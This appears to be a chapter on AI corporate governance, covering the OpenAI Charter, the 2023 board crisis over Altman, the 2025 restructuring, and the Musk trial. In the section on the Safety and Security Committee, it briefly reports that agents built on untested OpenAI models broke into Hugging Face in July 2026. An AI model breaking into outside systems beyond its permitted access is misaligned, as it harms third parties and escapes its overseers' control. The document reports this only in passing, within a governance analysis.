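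Hart and Zingales also say that the unrestricted takeover market in their model no longer exists in the United States. Delaware courts have made it hard to force out reluctant shareholders at a much lower price. Boards can also adopt a "poison pill", a defence that in practice makes a bidder win a shareholder vote first, and shareholders count the damage in full when they vote. The remaining drift comes partly from boards and fund managers who believe that the law obliges them to maximize the share price. But *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, notes that shareholders sometimes push companies towards actions that may lower their market value.

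A hostile bid could not succeed at most frontier developers, because founders or a foundation control the votes. Pressure on these companies has to come from other sources, such as their constant need for capital or the superstakeholders who want their shares to rise.

Competition complicates the choice further. Suppose two companies sell the same product, and making it cleanly costs more. If one does so, its polluting rival can undercut it, take the whole market and perhaps do more damage than the first company would have done by polluting. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and leave the question open. A developer that builds dangerous models because it trusts itself more than its rivals is in effect assuming that it is acceptable.

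### Remedies that AI companies adopted

AI developers have tried most of the remedies that Hart and Zingales consider:

| Remedy | Weakness, according to Hart and Zingales | Developers that use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra votes for the founder | Creates governance problems of its own | Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic |
| A mission in the certificate | Hard to write clearly and to enforce | OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI until 2024 |
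| A board of like-minded people who choose their successors | Can also protect incompetent managers | Anthropic, in part, through its trust |
| A charitable foundation with a large block of shares | None given; the brewer Carlsberg is their example | OpenAI |
| Shareholder votes on major policies | Works only if enough shareholders care | None that lets outside shareholders decide |

They doubted that benefit corporations would achieve much. Judges rarely punish an ordinary board for failing to maximize share value, although that goal is fairly easy to measure. A suit over a vague mission would be even harder to win. No suit had been reported by 2025, which fits their prediction.

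They favour voting as the remedy. In the example, a vote keeps the company clean whenever the median shareholder has a λ above 5/6, and it prevents bidders from exploiting the fact that each shareholder acts alone. AI companies have instead taken power from ordinary shareholders. That may be reasonable if the people who buy AI shares mostly want fast growth, because they would vote for it. But it makes the mission depend on the few people who have control.

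### The OpenAI Charter

Directors must follow the certificate of incorporation and normally can't change it without a shareholder vote, whereas managers can change a policy statement on the company's website whenever they like.

OpenAI has both kinds of text. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation, its equivalent of a certificate, fix its charitable purpose, as Not For Private Gain stressed in an earlier letter. The mission statement in its tax filings, by contrast, changed six times in nine years and lost the word "safely", according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the texts and shows that the 2024 version cut several sentences down to one, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Editing a tax filing does not amend the articles,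 but it can show which parts of a mission the managers still choose to mention.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the best-known policy statement in the industry. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also includes an unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

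The promise could be valuable if OpenAI kept it. In Gan's model, a race between two companies is much less likely to end in catastrophe than a race among three, even without help from the company that drops out. The promise would also reassure a careful company in the lead that it could slow down without losing to OpenAI.

But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values. A company that has spent billions of dollars trying to win will find it easy to conclude that no rival qualifies. The Charter also leaves the specifics to later agreements, and a deal by one leading developer to stop competing with another could raise antitrust problems.

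A rival that OpenAI refused to help would have little basis to sue, because the Charter is not a contract with it. The attorneys general had a better chance before the 2025 restructuring, when the nonprofit managed OpenAI's for-profit company and that company's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could therefore enforce the Charter through their authority over the nonprofit's board. A standard PBC certificate has no clause giving the mission that priority. When the group reviewed OpenAI's revised plan in May 2025, it listed the fate of the promise to stop and assist as "unknown".

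There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defended the company's structure by citing the promise as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. By September 2026 Anthropic, whose stated mission is close to OpenAI's, was ahead, and OpenAI was still competing with it. That doesn't prove a breach, since OpenAI could dispute that Anthropic was within two years of AGI or met the other conditions.

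OpenAI's more recent language is looser. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not repeat the 2018 Charter's promise to stop competing. He also wrote that OpenAI would update its positions as it learned more, and would be open about when, how and why its principles changed. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

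## The firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. On 17 November 2023 it used that power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in the job, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. The episode is still the most direct test of whether a board that investors did not choose can overrule the management of a frontier developer.

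### Capped profits and a board without investors

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. They created a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit and limited what its investors and staff could earn. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later investors to get lower ones.

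Caps this high matter only if the company becomes hugely profitable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that a cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. Microsoft's real cap was probably lower, because Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. OpenAI dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

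*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the nonprofit kept control by owning a small company that managed both the partnership and the operating business below it. Microsoft owned 49% of that business but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The operating agreement warned investors that the business might never make a profit and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

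OpenAI also tried to keep financial interests from influencing its board. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules applied only to directors, not to the staff and the supplier that OpenAI could not operate without.

### Four votes out of six

In November 2023 the board had six members, any four of whom could fire the chief executive. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

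Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified in October 2025 that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That became the case after several directors left. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

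*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day and removed Brockman from the board. They had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for the news.

### No successor who would defend the decision

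Brockman resigned within hours, and three more people left the same day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported.

The directors had named Murati interim chief executive without making sure of her support. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but she now worked to bring Altman back. Toner later testified that Murati would not stay on unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Murati was waiting to see how events turned out, Toner said, and did not realize that her own support would have done much to legitimize the decision.

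On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear was the second chief executive the board had appointed in three days, and neither he nor Murati would defend the firing. He threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

### Microsoft's offer, the staff letter and the share sale

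Microsoft had no vote on reinstating Altman, but it could make it safe for OpenAI's staff to leave. It announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Murati then became the first of more than 750 employees, about 95% of the staff, to sign a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned.

Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off, but it may have been able to influence OpenAI without making a threat.

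Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the 2026 trial that he had demanded Altman's return. He said he had wanted to stabilize OpenAI and had made contingency plans to hire its employees, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Text messages shown at the trial suggest he played a more active role. In one, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a settlement D'Angelo was trying to arrange and needed to prepare a "plan b".

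The staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, up from $29 billion earlier that year. After the firing, investors began to pull out, and some considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024, with Altman back in charge, at a valuation of $80 billion.

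On 20 November Sutskever signed the staff letter too. The three independent directors were still a majority of the four-person board and could have kept Altman out, but they would then have controlled a company with very few employees.

They settled on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer at board meetings. The departing directors kept Altman and Brockman off the new board at first and got OpenAI to promise a review of what had happened. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when the review ended.

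### The reasons the directors gave

According to OpenAI (2023), the board fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board's short public explanation gave no examples.

Many examples came out in the spring of 2026, when a federal court in California tried Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that the board fired Altman for a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. Another complaint was that Altman had not been open about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and warnings from senior managers. She said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling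 us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Sutskever told the jury he had spent about a year gathering evidence (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. She said she had still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026).

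Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". Quartz (2026) reported his complaint that the directors had given him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming.

Murati and Sutskever had both left to start AI companies, so they might have gained from damaging OpenAI. Sutskever also had reasons to go easy on OpenAI, because he still owned shares in it and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, but he stood by his main accusation. His agreement with Murati and two former directors makes it likely that all four sincerely distrusted Altman. It is weaker evidence that Altman told any particular lie, because much of what the directors knew came from Murati.

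### Whether safety was a cause

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review promised in the settlement. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately.

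Toner and Murati, who disagreed about the firing, both support part of this. Toner wrote soon afterwards that the board had not wanted to slow down OpenAI's work, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

But one of the alleged lies was about safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board to review new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department thought a new model could skip this review, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When she asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, his account did not match Altman's. Sutskever included the incident, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, in his memo. He later admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

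Other evidence also suggests that safety mattered to the directors. McCauley testified that the board had doubts about its oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, as long as he didn't have his "hand on agi". Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had warned that Altman paid too little attention to AI's risks.

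A dispute over Toner's research also linked safety to the fight for control of the board. In October 2023 she published a paper arguing that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews. Sutskever, who remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported her removal. A month later, he and Toner both voted to fire Altman.

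These accounts are more compatible than they first seem. The directors fired Altman because they did not trust what he told them, including some of what he told them about safety. Nobody has produced evidence that they fired him over a particular danger or to stop a particular model. But a board that can't rely on its chief executive's account of the safety reviews can't judge whether a model is ready, even if the model turns out to be harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point as a paid expert for Musk. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and lied about it, a nonprofit board could not accept that conduct.

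WilmerHale's conclusion is therefore too simple if it means that safety had nothing to do with the firing. The published summary also gives little of the underlying evidence, and the committee that commissioned the review was made up of directors who joined as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames the outcome on how OpenAI had distributed money and power. Its founders feared that shareholders would push the company towards profit, so they gave shareholders no vote. But OpenAI didn't have enough cash for the scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power it needed, so it paid for them partly with claims on future profits. This gave staff and Microsoft the same interest in growth that shareholders have, and unlike most shareholders, they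 could cripple the company by leaving.

Employees on ordinary salaries often prefer a stable company to a risky one, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it does very well. Owning many shares makes risk more attractive, since employees then share in the gains. AI researchers also have less to fear from failure than most workers, because competitors are eager to hire them.

The argument explains why all the pressure came from outside the formal structure, and it doesn't assume anyone was greedy. An employee might think the directors are right but own shares that will be worth $2.8 million if the company survives and nothing if most colleagues leave. Once nearly everyone else has signed the letter, refusing to sign would not save the board. Signing makes a quick settlement more likely, and the employee loses nothing by it if the threat works. Signing could therefore spread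 like a bank run, in which even customers who trust the bank withdraw their money because others are doing so.

The chapter describes two ways to change staff incentives. A company could grant more shares when it meets safety targets, but whoever measures safety would then control people's pay, and some dangers might appear only long after the shares had been granted. It could also pay staff in cash borrowed from investors who accept lower returns in exchange for a social mission, but few such investors exist. Only paying in cash would have made much difference in November 2023, because a safety bonus gives employees no reason to accept a decision that might make all their shares worthless.

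### Other explanations for the board's defeat

Any account of what happened inside OpenAI is partly guesswork, as the chapter acknowledges. The staff had a financial reason to revolt, but there are several other possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the directors justified their decision badly. They asked staff to accept the loss of a successful chief executive based on one vague accusation. Murati pressed the directors for more detail, and Shear, whom they had chosen, wanted evidence. A fuller account might at least have kept the support of the board's own appointees. But Murati already knew much of the evidence and still wanted Altman back, so publishing it would not have persuaded everyone.

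The board's inexperience is also well documented. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". He had repeated Murati's claim that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, at the startup investor Y Combinator, but had not checked it with the colleague who told her. He never spoke to several other people named in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him. WilmerHale faulted the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

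The chapter suggests that the nonprofit's directors may have been too far from daily work to know how the staff felt. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sutskever worked at OpenAI and also misjudged his colleagues, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way".

Some of the directors' mistakes came from trying to keep Altman from organizing against them. Consulting more people would have produced better evidence and perhaps a willing successor, but it would also have given him time to respond. A more experienced board might have hired outside lawyers and lined up a replacement in secret, but it would still have needed the staff and Microsoft to accept the change of chief executive.

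Loyalty to Altman is harder to separate from financial motives. Brockman, Pachocki and the others who resigned on the first day did so before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, which suggests loyalty or anger more than financial calculation. Hundreds of colleagues publicly declared their support for Altman. He and Brockman may have encouraged some of that feeling. McCauley said the directors heard reports that the two were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

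A purely financial explanation does not fit Sutskever well. According to evidence unsealed before the trial, his vested shares were worth $4 billion, yet he started the process that endangered them. He testified that he had not worried about losing them. He also gave a reason other than money for wanting the company to survive. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but thought it was "definitely" not true then.

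Toner's reported answer is defensible in principle, since a charity exists to serve its purpose rather than to preserve a business. But directors with this much power can overuse it as well as neglect it. In practice, a collapse would probably have sent most of OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them.

The weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors also considered keeping the work under leaders they trusted through a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed this and said she had not arranged the call with Anthropic. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

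Finally, the directors may have been wrong to fire Altman. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can lawfully fire a chief executive whom it could also have kept. Murati's position shows how someone could accept many of the complaints and still oppose firing him. The staff's near-unanimity is a weaker guide to whether the directors were wrong, since most of the staff had not seen the evidence.

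### How far one case can go

No published data can distinguish these explanations. If money drove the revolt, employees with large holdings should have signed sooner and in greater numbers than recent recruits with few shares. The total number of signatures can't test this, because almost everyone signed. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if the signatories had not stood to cash in. Their financial interest is a good reason to discount the letter as a judgment on Altman, but it doesn't show that they would have behaved differently without shares.

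Uber's experience in 2017 suggests that staff with shares do not always get their way. Large investors forced out its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, and he did not return, although more than a thousand employees petitioned for him to. Those employees were a much smaller part of the workforce than the signatories at OpenAI, and no other company had offered to hire them all. Uber's investors also wanted Kalanick gone, whereas OpenAI's largest investor sided with the staff.

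This case shows that a legal right to fire the chief executive doesn't guarantee control of the company. But one case can't show how often boards like OpenAI's would lose, or whether they would lose over a smaller decision. The directors tried to replace a popular leader in a single day, just before a large share sale. An order to test a model for three more months would have threatened far less of the staff's wealth and given them much less reason to leave.

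## OpenAI's restructuring and the enforcement of its charitable purpose

The board that fired Altman in 2023 did not answer to shareholders, because OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. Within a year, OpenAI's leaders were planning to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charities' assets on the public's behalf, could have challenged the plan in court, and they used that power to negotiate a different plan.

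### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no owners. Nobody may take its profits, and its directors must use everything it has for the purpose in its founding document. They can sell its assets, but only for a fair price, and the money has to serve the same purpose. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1996, about $3 billion went to two new health foundations.

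Money is a decent substitute for a charity's insurance business, but a worse one for control of OpenAI. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the power to stop a dangerous model may do more for that purpose than any number of grants.

The people a charity exists to help usually can't sue it, because there are too many of them and none has a special claim. The state attorney general acts for them instead. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both states supervise it. Donors can seldom sue either, because a gift belongs to the charity once made. The main exception is for gifts made on specific terms, which Musk relied on when he sued OpenAI.

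This leaves enforcement mostly to two elected officials, who also have other priorities. For example, OpenAI's first promise in its 2025 agreement with California is to keep its headquarters in the state, which doesn't benefit most of humanity.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the restructuring plan came out. Under the plan, the nonprofit would give up control of the business in exchange for a valuable stake in it (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). California also began asking questions, including what the charity's assets were worth (The Markup, 2025).

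Investors were pushing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, the Japanese company leading OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025, could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI refused, but the bid made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was worth little. In April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the assets. The same month, the open letter Not For Private Gain, whose organizers included a former OpenAI employee, asked California and Delaware to stop the restructuring.

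On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. But ten days later its lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

Jennings credits the reversal to pressure from herself and Bonta, while the coalition says its campaign got California to investigate. Both could be right, because the campaigners' arguments may have prompted the investigation, while the attorneys general had the power to go to court.

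### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. It left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft with about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the investors' profit caps. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure, but would receive $2.6 trillion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out only $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, but would receive $130 billion with the stake. In this example, the stake leaves the nonprofit worse off whenever total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

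The real break-even point is unknown, because OpenAI never published the total of its caps and planned to raise them over time. OpenAI promised the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover part of the difference. Still, although the deal made the charity richer in ordinary futures, it left the charity much poorer if AI transforms the economy, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

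The fairness of the exchange is still in dispute. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but its announcement gives no valuation. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's own assurance that the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

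The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk a little since then. Aguilar and Bracy still put it at 26% in July 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion, about 23% of the $852 billion valuation the Associated Press reported in June. The size of the stake doesn't affect the Foundation's control, which comes from a special class of shares called Class N.

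### The conditions

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal in return for a long list of commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of these commitments, and Delaware's list is similar.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| Appointing directors | Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them. |
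| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter as its principles for pursuing it. |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money. |
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop a release. |
| Overlapping directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board. |
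| The Foundation's consent | The company needs it to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. |
| Notice to California | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. |
| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. |

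The rule on safety decisions is the most valuable of these. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh shareholders' money against harm to outsiders almost however they like. But when OpenAI's directors decide whether to test a model for three more months, they have to ignore the cost of the delay, even if it is $200 million. Not For Private Gain had asked for a certificate that puts the mission ahead of profit, and this rule does so only for safety and security.

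OpenAI has not published its interpretation of those words, so nobody outside the company knows exactly what they cover. They surely cover the release of a model that could help somebody build a weapon. They may or may not cover a contract with the Pentagon, or a decision to train a much larger model next year. OpenAI's directors will usually be the first to decide whether the words apply.

The notice rule gives California's attorney general time to respond to a proposal, but no power to veto it. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal, and then has to persuade OpenAI or take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The Foundation's board may also give up the Foundation's Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control and its right to block changes. That would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, though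 the agreement doesn't mention this situation.

The agreement gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but omits the word "sole" from its power to remove them, so it doesn't rule out other shareholders having a right to remove them too. If they did, the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

### What the Safety and Security Committee may do

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the company's directors.

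The committee also has "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. That right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has to show the contract to the attorney general but hasn't published it. Nearly the same people direct both parties, so they could agree to weaken it. The main protection is that OpenAI must tell California about any important change.

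The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but that may also come too late to prevent harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. The approval right might let the committee block a dangerous test, but that depends on the wording of the unpublished contract.

The committee has slowed some releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. According to Not For Private Gain, he didn't name the models, and the group didn't know when or why the committee had intervened. The committee existed before the restructuring, so some of the delays may predate the powers that the attorneys general secured for it.

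In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee, according to CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). While at OpenAI, he had helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback. He left in 2021 to study whether models might threaten the people who build them. On joining, he wrote that there was a substantial risk of losing control of AI in the very near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. His appointment suggests that the committee was not chosen only to approve whatever the company wanted.

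### Directors who sit on both boards

When the restructuring closed, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. In July 2026 David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards. Both banks are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website.

The overlap between the two boards nearly cancels the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors. If one director behaves badly, the others can remove them. But if most of the directors make the same mistake on the company's board, they would have to recognize it as Foundation directors and replace themselves.

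Directors who sit on both boards also owe different duties on each. Suppose OpenAI wants to spend $10 billion on a data centre that would speed up its next model. As company directors, they must weigh shareholders' returns if this is an ordinary business decision, but as Foundation directors they must put the charity's mission first. The attorneys general required annual training on these conflicts, but the company's own chief compliance officer provides it, along with outside lawyers.

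One argument for some overlap is that directors who see the company's plans and accounts are harder to mislead than directors who supervise from outside and meet a few times a year. The 2023 board misjudged the staff badly, and a more distant one might do even worse. But the chair's right to attend company meetings gives him much of the same information without the conflict, and OpenAI could extend that right to other Foundation directors.

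Two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board can ask awkward questions, but they can't outvote the other directors. Christiano could be the second such director. The report of his appointment mentions only the Foundation's board, and he satisfies Delaware's version of the rule if he stays off the company's board. California's version requires a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025. In that case, OpenAI would have needed an existing director to leave the company's board by late October 2026.

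The Foundation also seems to have few staff to help it supervise the company. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked on this full time. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but it had no chief executive. It could demand more help, because the company must provide reasonable staff and resources free of charge and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. A lack of staff would therefore be partly the board's own choice. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

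The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI is a further reason to doubt that it would halt a model. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a model had cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would have lost about $7 billion on the stock alone, roughly 170 times its grants that year. Its directors don't keep the money, but they might still persuade themselves that a richer Foundation can do more good.

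Robert Weissman of Public Citizen overstated the case when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" on the grounds that it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The nonprofit's directors fired the chief executive in 2023, although they lost the confrontation that followed, and Kolter later testified to the delays. But the Foundation now depends mostly on its safety committee for independent judgment, and another confrontation like the one in 2023 seems unlikely while the two boards share most of their members.

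### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. He also sought damages, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion and Capital Brief at more than $180 billion.

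OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also called the suit an attempt by Musk, who owned xAI, to slow down a competitor. In April 2025, Bonta's office had refused to join the case, saying that Musk had not shown how it would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk could afford a case of this size, but he also had an unusually strong interest in hurting OpenAI.

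The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury decided that he had known about the conduct he complained of by 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

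The jurors answered only the questions about timing. They didn't decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust he could enforce, whether OpenAI broke the trust's terms, or whether anyone profited unlawfully, so OpenAI's win doesn't clear it of the accusation. What Musk knew in 2021 also doesn't determine whether the nonprofit's 2025 exchange was fair.

Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court. No ruling had been reported by early December. The appeal will be hard to win because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge said so much evidence supported this finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune (2026)).

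The attorneys general don't face the same deadline. California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust. Bonta's promise not to oppose the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing important, and he reserved all his other rights. So the question the jury never reached could still come before a court, in a case brought by the state instead of a competitor.

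### Whether the states have used their powers

The coalition behind the April 2025 petition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, urged Bonta to act during the trial. *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (Economic Security Project, 2026) argued that the evidence cast doubt on what OpenAI had told him, and asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the board's independence. Later the coalition asked him to investigate a contract with the chip company Cerebras as possible self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders (Russell). In July the attorney general's office confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, according to Aguilar and Bracy, who did not report what the investigation covered.

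There is no public sign that either state has renegotiated its terms or asked a court to enforce them. Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance in September and found no amendment to the company's certificate and no known event that would have required 21 days' notice. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to put the mission first in safety decisions, because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had not published its first annual report, which was due around the end of October.

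California's November suit over the break-in relies on consumer protection and nuisance law instead of the 2025 conditions. Bonta may have chosen those laws because they don't require him to prove what the directors were thinking when they made a safety decision. But this choice leaves the conditions untested in court. Any penalty that the Foundation pays will also come out of charitable assets that he is supposed to protect.

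### OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public

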